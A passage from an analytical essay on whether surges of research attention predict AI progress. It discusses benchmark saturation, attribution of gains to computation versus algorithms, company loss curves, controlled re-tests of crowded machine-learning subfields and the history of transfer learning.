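SE is the standard error of the difference, the typical gap that chance alone would produce between the scores of two equally good systems. If the five best systems have nearly the same score, $R$ is near 0 and the index $S$ is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

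That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests do not dominate the results. If a test has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 90% and 88%, they treat it as a test of 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points and an index of 0.82, or highly saturated. With the usual formula, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero, or not saturated. When they tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also ignores whether scores are high, so it counts a test as saturated even if the best systems all remain at 30%.

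Akhtar and colleagues base their analysis of attention on the index's ranking, which is its more stable part. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but they were also older. After controlling for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 (p = 0.12). The correlation was 0.13 for the growth rate of citations, a closer measure of a surge in attention, and 0.05 for how often a benchmark appeared in companies' technical reports. They conclude that time and exposure explain saturation better than popularity does.

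The evidence does not rule out a moderate link between citations and saturation. Citation counts seem to have been available for 53 of the 60 benchmarks, which gives the correlation of 0.22 a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.47. A link is harder to find in this sample because most of the benchmarks were either highly cited or regularly used by major companies. Including benchmarks nobody adopted might change the result. The evidence for age as an explanation is also weak, since the share of saturated benchmarks rose only from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, and the trend was not statistically significant.

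### Computation, data and algorithms

When scores rise on many tests at once, the gains probably have a common cause. Researchers usually divide the possible causes into more computation, more or better data, and better algorithms. Only better algorithms come mainly from research ideas, so their share of the gains indicates how much of the progress extra research could have caused.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this division for ImageNet, an image-recognition test, in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022). They fitted an equation relating accuracy to computation, data and the date, then divided the improvement among the causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method is necessary because the causes reinforce each other. If extra computation alone would add 10 points, a better algorithm alone would add 4, and both together would add 20, then computation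 contributes 10 points when it is added first and 16 when it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 13, and the algorithm gets the remaining 7. Six of the 20 points arise only from the combination, and the method splits them equally.

Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms had been about as important as more computation. Two years later, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and others, applied a similar approach to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two language-modelling tests. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Growth in computation still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

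These estimates treat algorithmic progress as a smooth trend, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to one change rather than to small gains from thousands of papers. Earlier work implied that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure their effects, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design for text, with the Transformer.

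The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so it doesn't show up in small experiments. If a method's advantage over its rival doubles each time computation rises tenfold, and it halves the computation needed in a small experiment, it reduces the computation needed 64-fold in one that is 100,000 times as large. The value of the original research therefore depends on how much computing power later becomes available. Research value is also spread very unevenly across papers, so a subfield with 50 papers that include one such innovation may contribute more than a subfield with 1,000 papers and none.

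### One capability score for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far general improvement explains scores on individual tests. They gave every model $m$ a single capability score, $C_m$, and every benchmark $b$ a difficulty, $D_b$, and fitted

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The slope $\alpha_b$ depends on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit used 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

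The equation shows how steady progress in general models can look like separate histories of progress in different subfields. In a simple example, three benchmarks each have a slope of 1 and the best model improves by one unit, which takes slightly under two years at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Much too hard for the model | 5% | 13% |
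| As difficult as the model is capable | 50% | 73% |
| Much too easy for the model | 95% | 98% |

The three subfields' scores differ only because some tests were harder than others relative to the systems' abilities. An analyst who saw only the scores might wrongly credit the middle subfield with a breakthrough and look for its cause in that subfield's papers. Over a longer period, scores on a single benchmark would first look stalled, then jump, then flatten, which may explain some of the curves that Ott and colleagues found.

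The single capability score explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of this fit is circular, because each result also helped determine the capability score of the model that produced it. Still, a subfield's own research can explain at most part of the remaining variation.

Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a test of software repair and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different abilities. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a similar case. Three measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a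 problem in writing before they answer. A fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML V2, did not. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not directed their recent training at that kind of task. Concentrated effort may therefore raise particular scores, but this effort took place inside companies and would hardly affect a subfield's paper count.

A fairer test of research attention would use the same leftover differences. It would count the papers on a task up to some date, then check whether scores on that task later rose faster than expected from the general improvement of models. This would remove most of the gains that came from outside the subfield, but not all, because companies may choose to train their models on tasks that researchers are already discussing.

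Ho and colleagues also updated the estimates of algorithmic progress. They first measured how much capability rises with computation within families of models that share the same training recipe. Any further rise counts as algorithmic:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

Here $F_m$ is the computation used in training, $k$ is the effect of computation, and $b$ is the quality of the recipe. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, $k$ averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, every year. Total capability rose by 0.55 a year, and better recipes account for roughly half of that increase.

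The range around the sixfold estimate runs from no improvement to 50-fold, mostly because the three families give different values of $k$. A training recipe also includes the choice of data, so the estimate includes gains from both better data and better algorithms. Preparing better data may take a lot of work without producing a new, publishable method.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Two companies have since released their own figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. This measure does not rely on a set of questions that models can saturate. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated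 that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computation, would have suggested a slowdown.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and public estimates have usually been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computation used to train recent models, they attribute too much of the gains to it rather than to algorithms. The earlier finding that computation contributed more may therefore not hold for the latest models. Kaplan has better data than any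 outside researcher, but outsiders can't yet check most of it.

OpenAI's measured gains may also have come well after the research that produced them. A forum user writing as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden improvement has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research arriving together. If that is right, the research was spread over 2024 and 2025, but almost all of the measured gain appeared in 2026. Comparing each year's effort with the same year's progress would then make research look unproductive for two years and extremely productive in the third.

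Loss also leaves out an important part of training, the reinforcement learning that companies use after pretraining to teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

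Different measures can therefore put a speed-up in different years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, as companies turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss curve bends in February 2026, but capability indexes show no matching break. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The two dates are almost two years apart, so the choice of measure could reverse whether research attention appears to come before or after progress.

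### Research that never becomes a paper

Paper counts miss much of the research behind these general models because companies keep it secret. Kaplan says companies rarely share data such as loss curves. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledging that publishing the company's figures helps competitors see where it stands.

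Even an outside review with unusual access reveals only part of a company's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have the most reason to withhold the results that would most help competitors, so the missing material is not a random sample of their research.

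This can make attention look like a worse predictor than it is, or even reverse the apparent relation. Suppose 300 researchers work on a method and publish 200 papers a year. The method begins to work, and companies hire half of the researchers, who then stop publishing. Papers fall to 100 a year, while total effort stays the same and the new employers supply far more computing power. If scores then rise quickly, progress will appear to speed up as attention falls. Besiroglu (2020) inferred effort from publications, so those estimates would be harder to repeat on today's benchmarks.

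Counting company staff would still miss some of the research effort, because AI systems now do some of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs and how they allocate their computing power. These figures would give economists a better measure of total effort. An analyst studying a single subfield would also need to know how the staff, AI systems and computing power were divided among methods.

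## Controlled re-tests of crowded subfields

Published papers can report progress that never happened. To check for this, some researchers run controlled re-tests of competing published methods, ideally giving each method the same data, network size and amount of tuning. In several crowded subfields, most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared when the methods were re-tested this way.

### How papers can report gains when methods aren't improving

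A record can rise by luck alone because it is the best of many noisy scores. With 100 equally good methods and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score will on average be about 1.25 points above the typical one. If somebody runs the winning method again, its expected lead over the typical score is zero.

A subfield like this would also seem to be advancing steadily. The first score is a record by default, the next has a one in two chance of beating it, the one after that has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is

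$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 5.2$$

With only ten methods, there would be about three records. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines how to correct reported benchmark scores for the winner's curse, the tendency of luck to inflate the winning score, when developers have tuned a language-model system on the same benchmark.

Unequal tuning has a similar effect within a single paper. Most methods have settings, such as how fast the network learns, that researchers choose by trial and error. A team might try ten settings of its own method but run the older method it wants to beat, called the baseline, only once. Even if the settings make no difference and the methods are equally good, the best of those ten runs will beat the baseline ten times in eleven. In practice the settings matter a great deal, so the advantage is larger. *Troubling Trends in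 Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a case in which a series of gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, topped the leaderboard.

Weak baselines can also spread from paper to paper, because authors often copy a rival method's published score instead of running the method themselves. In research on graphs (networks of linked items, such as molecules or social contacts), *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed gave at least one method a significantly worse score than another paper had already reported for it. The rate was lower for a group of datasets with a manually maintained leaderboard, where authors could easily look up the best score.

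A better baseline does not always remove all of a new method's gain. In an early version of *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), a new method beat an untuned baseline by about 41 points on three audio datasets. Tuning the baseline reduced the lead to about 18 points on two of them.

Lipton and Steinhardt speculate that the rapid growth of machine learning contributes to these problems by leaving too few experienced reviewers for the number of papers. They also say that reproducibility standards had improved a lot over the previous decade. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, blames a "complexity premium", meaning that reviewers take large models and elaborate methods as a sign of depth. If reviewers do prefer complexity, authors have little reason to show that a simple method works just as well.

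### Re-tests from 2009 to 2021

This complaint predates deep learning. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the many improvements reported in document search research "don't add up". *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) cites that study as a forerunner of its own work on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users.

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural networks for recommending items to users. The researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, even after asking the original teams for code or data and waiting 30 days. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone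 put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. The seventh network clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear one. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

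Each network competed against several simple methods, so the simple side had several chances to win. That could decide a close comparison, but it could not explain a gap of 12 points.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart, which is useful for image search. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of a classic 2006 method, the contrastive loss. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) suggests that some of the low scores for that method come from a 2016 paper that trained on only a small share of the available image pairs. In a batch of 32 images, for example, the 2016 paper would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers repeated the low scores.

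Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning, then trained each one ten times. The classic method was the most accurate on bird photographs, at 68.1%. The best newer methods beat it by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on products, so 13 years of research had brought some progress, but far less than the papers claimed.

A re-test of domain generalization found even smaller differences between methods. This subfield aims to train a system on several kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it works on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialised methods with plain training on all the images together. The researchers tried 20 random settings for each method and test and repeated the entire study three times,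 training 45,900 networks in all. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy across seven datasets, while the specialised methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that the specialised methods can help. When they chose each method's settings using images from the test domain, which a real user would not have, one method scored 70.2% on a set of coloured digits, compared with 58.5% for plain training. The method may contain a useful idea that nobody knew how to tune properly. But three years later, *ERM++* (2023) reported that a better-tuned version of plain training beat all the recent methods on the same set of tests.

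Some subfields lacked the comparisons needed to judge progress. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which shrinks a network by removing some of its connections. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 of them. Where Blalock and colleagues could compare results, newer methods did not consistently beat older ones. Some researchers had also reinvented old methods. For instance, a well-known 2015 paper reintroduced a technique from 1989 that removes the connections with the smallest weights.

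Blalock and colleagues found repeated evidence that pruning can shrink networks substantially with little or no loss of accuracy. It was doubtful, though, whether each new variant improved on the last. If the main gain came from an early idea and many papers on variants followed, attention lagged behind progress in that subfield.

The results of the image-generator study are more mixed than these negative results, though it is often grouped with them. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) tried 100 settings for each of seven versions on four sets of images, then retrained the best setting of each version 50 times. It concluded that most versions could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and found no evidence that any version consistently beat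 one from the paper that introduced GANs. The scores below measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

| Version | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (non-saturating) GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The Wasserstein GAN performed about as well as the original GAN on digits and better on the other three datasets. With the gradient penalty, it did much better on faces but much worse on digits. The gaps on faces are too large to be explained by random variation between training runs. Lucic and colleagues are right that a version's ranking depends on the dataset and the tuning budget, but their results don't show that GAN research made no progress.

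Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant, and trained the unmodified network five times to measure how much results varied between runs. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions included new activation functions, the formulas a network applies between its layers, and a simpler way of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a large network for each word, also helped.

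Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the tuning settings fixed, which may have favoured the unmodified Transformer because the settings already suited it. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review their code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 different changes and networks at least five times as large (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026). Only two changes produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons, and one of those failed to train at a larger size.

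Even the result for Softpick, the one change that survived, is less certain than it looks. Softpick raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while the unmodified network varied by about 0.2 points between runs. But Zhao and colleagues estimated that variation from only three runs. A test that allows for the small number of runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, and multiplying it by 19 to correct for the 19 comparisons gives 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

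The baseline in this study had improved, since it included SwiGLU, one of the activation functions that did well in Narang and colleagues' tests. A subfield can therefore advance even if most of its papers add nothing, as long as researchers find the few useful changes and build on them.

Zhao and colleagues also found a problem with measuring progress by loss. One change raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary tests by 16 percentage points. The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic have published may be reliable for similar models, but a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability when the network design changes.

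Work on reasoning models surged after OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with many groups publishing methods for improving small models with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues re-tested a number of these methods in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (April 2025). One popular test, the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. A model's score could vary by up to 15 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

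Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on each exam. The table shows some of the results, as percentages.

| Model | Extra training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Starting point | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker | Imitation of larger models' reasoning | 30.5 | 26.0 |

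The Open-RS models, whose reported gains were 10% to 15%, showed no significant improvement in the re-test. Of the methods that started from the small R1-Distill model, only DeepScaleR produced robust gains across the tests. Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not yet learned to reason this way. Models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones made large gains, which mostly carried over to the newer exam.

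Despite these results, reinforcement learning accounted for much of OpenAI's improvement between GPT-4o and o3. The method had succeeded at large companies before the surge of papers, and most of the small-scale variants that followed added little. Pruning followed a similar order, but unlike pruning, reinforcement learning went on to produce further large gains inside companies.

Noise also makes it hard to compare other ways of improving reasoning. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) compared ten reasoning strategies on the same model and found that scores from 30 repeated runs overlapped so much that a single run of each could reverse their ranking.

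The largest recent re-test concerns agent evolution, in which a program improves an AI agent by rewriting its instructions, notes or supporting software, without retraining the model. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) collected 171 results from nine papers. The papers' new methods led their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 percentage points. None of the results included an estimate of variability, and only six were averages over more than one run of the method.

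Zeng and colleagues then ran seven methods a total of 1,030 times to find out how many runs a fair comparison needs. For a real difference of $\Delta$ points, the number of runs per method is

$$N \geq 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation in quality between separate runs of a method, and $\sigma$ is the noise in scoring each result. The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the combined standard deviation is 4.1 points, detecting a difference of 3.4 points takes 23 runs of each method. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, researchers who ran each method once would pick the best of four only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

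Some papers had reported gains of 10 to 40 points, which are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues traced most of these gains to flaws in the tests, such as a grader that accepted an answer in only one format. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect in models that learn from databases, where correcting the task lowered the affected methods' scores by two to six points.

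Agent evolution also shows how a crowded subfield can waste real improvements. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate sets of instructions and tested each one many times. Some were better than others, and the best candidate improved as the pool grew. But the usual selection procedures picked the better of two candidates only about half the time. If researchers choose among published methods in a similar way, extra attention to a subfield will produce more good ideas but won't help researchers recognise them.

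### Where reported gains held up

ImageNet is the best-known case in which gains on a heavily used benchmark held up on new test data. After almost a decade of competition on the same images, the best networks might have been adapting to the test instead of getting better at recognising objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by a slightly larger margin. They attribute the fall mainly to the new images being a little harder.

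Test size partly explains the contrast with the reasoning papers. If a model gets 75% of ImageNet's 50,000 standard test images right, the standard error from the choice of images is about 0.2 percentage points. For a model that gets 30% on a 30-question exam, it is about 8 points. AlexNet's lead of almost 11 points in 2012 was therefore far too large to be luck, but a lead of 3 points on AIME could easily be luck. A forecaster can make this comparison without running experiments, by dividing the reported gain by the likely noise.

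However, new test images check for only one kind of error. They do not show whether a method won because its developers used a larger network or tuned it for longer. Recht and colleagues showed that ImageNet models really had improved, but not which papers' ideas caused the improvement.

### Why re-tests can't show how many surges are empty

Researchers usually re-test a subfield because they already suspect a problem, and a re-test that overturns published claims interests readers more than one that confirms them. These studies therefore don't show that most popular subfields make no progress. Researchers have also re-tested other areas they suspected of problems, including few-shot learning, domain adaptation and interpretability.

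Suppose 200 subfields have had a surge of papers, and researchers re-test ten and find no real gains in eight. This result supports different estimates depending on how they chose the ten. If they chose at random, they could estimate that roughly 80% of the 200 subfields made no real gains, with a wide margin of error. But if they chose the ten that looked worst, the other 190 might all have made progress, and the true share without gains could be as low as 4%.

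Deep learning did better in a broader sample. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) used language models to build simple methods for 36 prediction tasks from studies in major scientific journals. The simple methods matched or beat the published deep learning method on 12 tasks and did worse on the other 24. But the sample is of individual tasks, not subfields that had a surge of attention. To estimate the share of surges that brought no technical progress, researchers would need to list the surges, draw some at random, and re-test the methods from before and after each one.

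## Transfer learning

Some surges of papers came before large gains. The best-known example is transfer learning, which means reusing what a model learned on one task for another. Papers on it multiplied during the 2010s, and by the end of the decade the technique had transformed language processing. However, the line of research that produced those gains did not stand out in the paper counts.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

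Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky (2021), in *Small Data’s Big AI Potential*, give the example of a developer who wants an app to identify rare birds but has only a handful of photographs of each species. The usual approach takes three steps:

1. In pretraining, the developer trains a network on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, or downloads a network that somebody else has trained on it.
2. The developer removes the network's last layer, which sorts images into ImageNet's categories, and adds a new layer with one output for each bird species.
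3. In fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on the bird photographs, usually in small steps so that the network keeps most of what it has learned.

This works because the network's early layers detect edges and its later layers detect more complex parts such as faces, and these features also help it recognize birds. Freezing the pretrained layers and training only the new one takes less compute.

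Ruder (2017), in *Transfer Learning*, uses a more formal definition from a 2010 survey by Sinno Pan and Qiang Yang. A domain $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the possible inputs, $\mathcal{X}$, and how often each occurs, $P(X)$. A task $\mathcal{T}$ consists of the possible labels, $\mathcal{Y}$, and the probability of each label for a given input, $P(Y|X)$. Transfer learning uses a source domain and task, marked $S$, to help with a target domain and task, marked $T$, where

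$$\mathcal{D}_S \neq \mathcal{D}_T \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{T}_S \neq \mathcal{T}_T$$

This definition is broad. In the bird example, the labels change. A pedestrian detector trained on daytime images and used at night keeps its labels, but $P(X)$ changes, which is a case of domain adaptation. If a classifier is trained on English documents and then used to sort German ones, $\mathcal{X}$ itself changes. A count of papers on transfer learning therefore combines methods that have little in common.

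### Attention and gains side by side

In December 1995, a two-day workshop called "Learning to Learn" met in Vail, Colorado, after NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers selected 11 of the 21 submissions for short talks. Their list of promising methods included learning features from a large body of unlabelled data before training on a smaller labelled set, which is roughly how language models worked 23 years later. In their *Guest Editors’ Introduction* to a journal issue that grew out of the workshop, Pratt and Thrun (1997) wrote that transfer had recently received "considerable attention".

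Pan and Yang's survey later became the standard reference. Guth and de Campos (2019), in *Research Frontiers in Transfer Learning*, reviewed 1,289 papers from 2009 to March 2019 and found that the survey was the most cited, with 2,240 citations.

The best-known forecast came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, in a 2016 tutorial, *Nuts and Bolts of Building Applications using Deep Learning*. According to Ruder, Ng said that transfer learning would be the next driver of machine learning's commercial success, after supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Ng drew a chart of this, but its axes had no labels, so it gave no date or quantity to check.

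Ng's forecast did not simply follow research attention. Ruder observed that transfer learning was less visible at the time than reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels. Ruder's case for the forecast was that companies needed transfer learning, because they had accurate models but lacked labelled data for most of the situations where they wanted to use them.

Transfer learning produced its first large gains in computer vision. From 2014, researchers found that networks trained on ImageNet were a good starting point for many other tasks, including object detection, which means finding each object in an image and drawing a box around it. Language processing had nothing as effective. In 2017 Ruder wrote that a general training task for language, comparable to ImageNet, seemed "currently out of reach", though language modelling, or predicting the next word, was the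 closest candidate.

In January 2018, *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) helped to show that language modelling could fill this role. It introduced ULMFiT, a method that beat specialised systems on six text classification tasks. ULMFiT first trains a network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. It then continues the same training on the target texts, such as film reviews, without using their labels. Finally, it adds a classifier and trains with the labels, adjusting the pretrained layers gradually.

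*Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports that ULMFiT misclassified 4.6% of the film reviews in a standard test when it averaged two models, one of which read the text backwards. A single model misclassified 5.2%, and a rerun of the published code did somewhat worse.

BERT followed in October 2018. It is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, and then needs only one extra output layer for each new task. *BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) reported records on eleven tasks. The record score on the GLUE language tasks rose by 7.7 points, and accuracy on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rose by 4.6 points to 86.7%. Later language models could often do a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

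| Period | Attention | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | Workshop and special journal issue | Small experiments |
| 2009–2013 | Pan and Yang's survey; papers begin to multiply | AlexNet shows how much a network can learn from ImageNet |
| 2014–2017 | Ng's forecast | ImageNet networks improve many other vision tasks |
| 2018 | Paper growth dips in Guth and de Campos's data | ULMFiT and BERT set records in language |
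| 2019–2021 | Rapid growth in papers continues | Larger language models learn tasks from a prompt |

Whether attention led or lagged progress depends on the starting point. If the surge began in 1995, it came 19 years before the gains in vision, too long for most funders to wait. Ng's forecast came two years after those gains and two years before the gains in language. Guth and de Campos's count fell in the year ULMFiT and BERT appeared, although a dip in a single year may only reflect delays in indexing papers.

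### Domain adaptation and its re-tests

Domain adaptation is a large strand of transfer learning with its own benchmarks. In a typical unsupervised problem, a developer has labelled photographs of animals and wants a classifier trained on them to work on unlabelled drawings. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that there are hundreds of algorithms for unsupervised domain adaptation.

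DANN, an influential method from 2016, adds a second classifier trained to distinguish photographs from drawings using the features the main network extracts. The main network is trained to extract features that make this impossible. If photographs and drawings produce the same kinds of features, a classifier that works on one should also work on the other.

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) re-tested domain adaptation methods, as they had done for metric learning. They first surveyed 49 conference papers. On OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, the largest average lead that new methods reported over DANN on any one task grew from 4.0 percentage points in 2017 to 20.3 in 2021. They then re-ran algorithms from 20 papers, trying 100 settings for each algorithm on each task. In these runs, the largest lead over DANN on OfficeHome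 was 7.9 points.

The differences were even smaller when averaged over all tasks. The table shows percent accuracy on OfficeHome and Office31, an older and smaller dataset.

| Method | Office31 | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| DANN (2016) | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| Best method in the re-test | 88.7 | 69.8 |

Domain adaptation helped by about seven points on each dataset. DANN provided 5.4 of those points on Office31 and 3.1 on OfficeHome, so the many later papers added 2.0 and 4.1 points. Seven of the 29 variants did worse on OfficeHome than no adaptation. Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule for every algorithm, which may have held some back.

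Even these gains depend on information that a real user would not have. Without labels for the target images, a user cannot directly check which settings work for a method. Of the 35 papers with official code, 30 had code that used the target labels to choose settings.

When Musgrave and colleagues chose models without target labels, accuracy usually fell by more than the best methods' lead over DANN. On the transfer from product images to artworks, for example, the most accurate model scored 66.5%, but the model they chose using one label-free check scored 50.2%. A model with no adaptation scored 59.5% on a slightly different set of the same artworks.

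Later studies found the same weakness. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* describes it as a mini "replication crisis". *SKADA-Bench* (2024) reports that many of the original papers did not say how they chose their settings, and that several others used target labels. *UDA-Bench* (2024) adds that researchers had concentrated on new algorithms and neglected basic questions, such as how much unlabelled data these methods can use.

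Better pretraining mattered more than better adaptation. *PAS* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the best pretrained networks beat the best adaptation methods without using any data from the target domain. When researchers combined adaptation with a modern pretrained network, older adaptation methods outperformed the newest ones. This suggests that some of the newer methods' gains depended on the particular networks their inventors used.

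### Why general pretraining won

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) had found something similar in ordinary image classification. It tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other image datasets. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the best networks beat every specialised transfer method published for those datasets.

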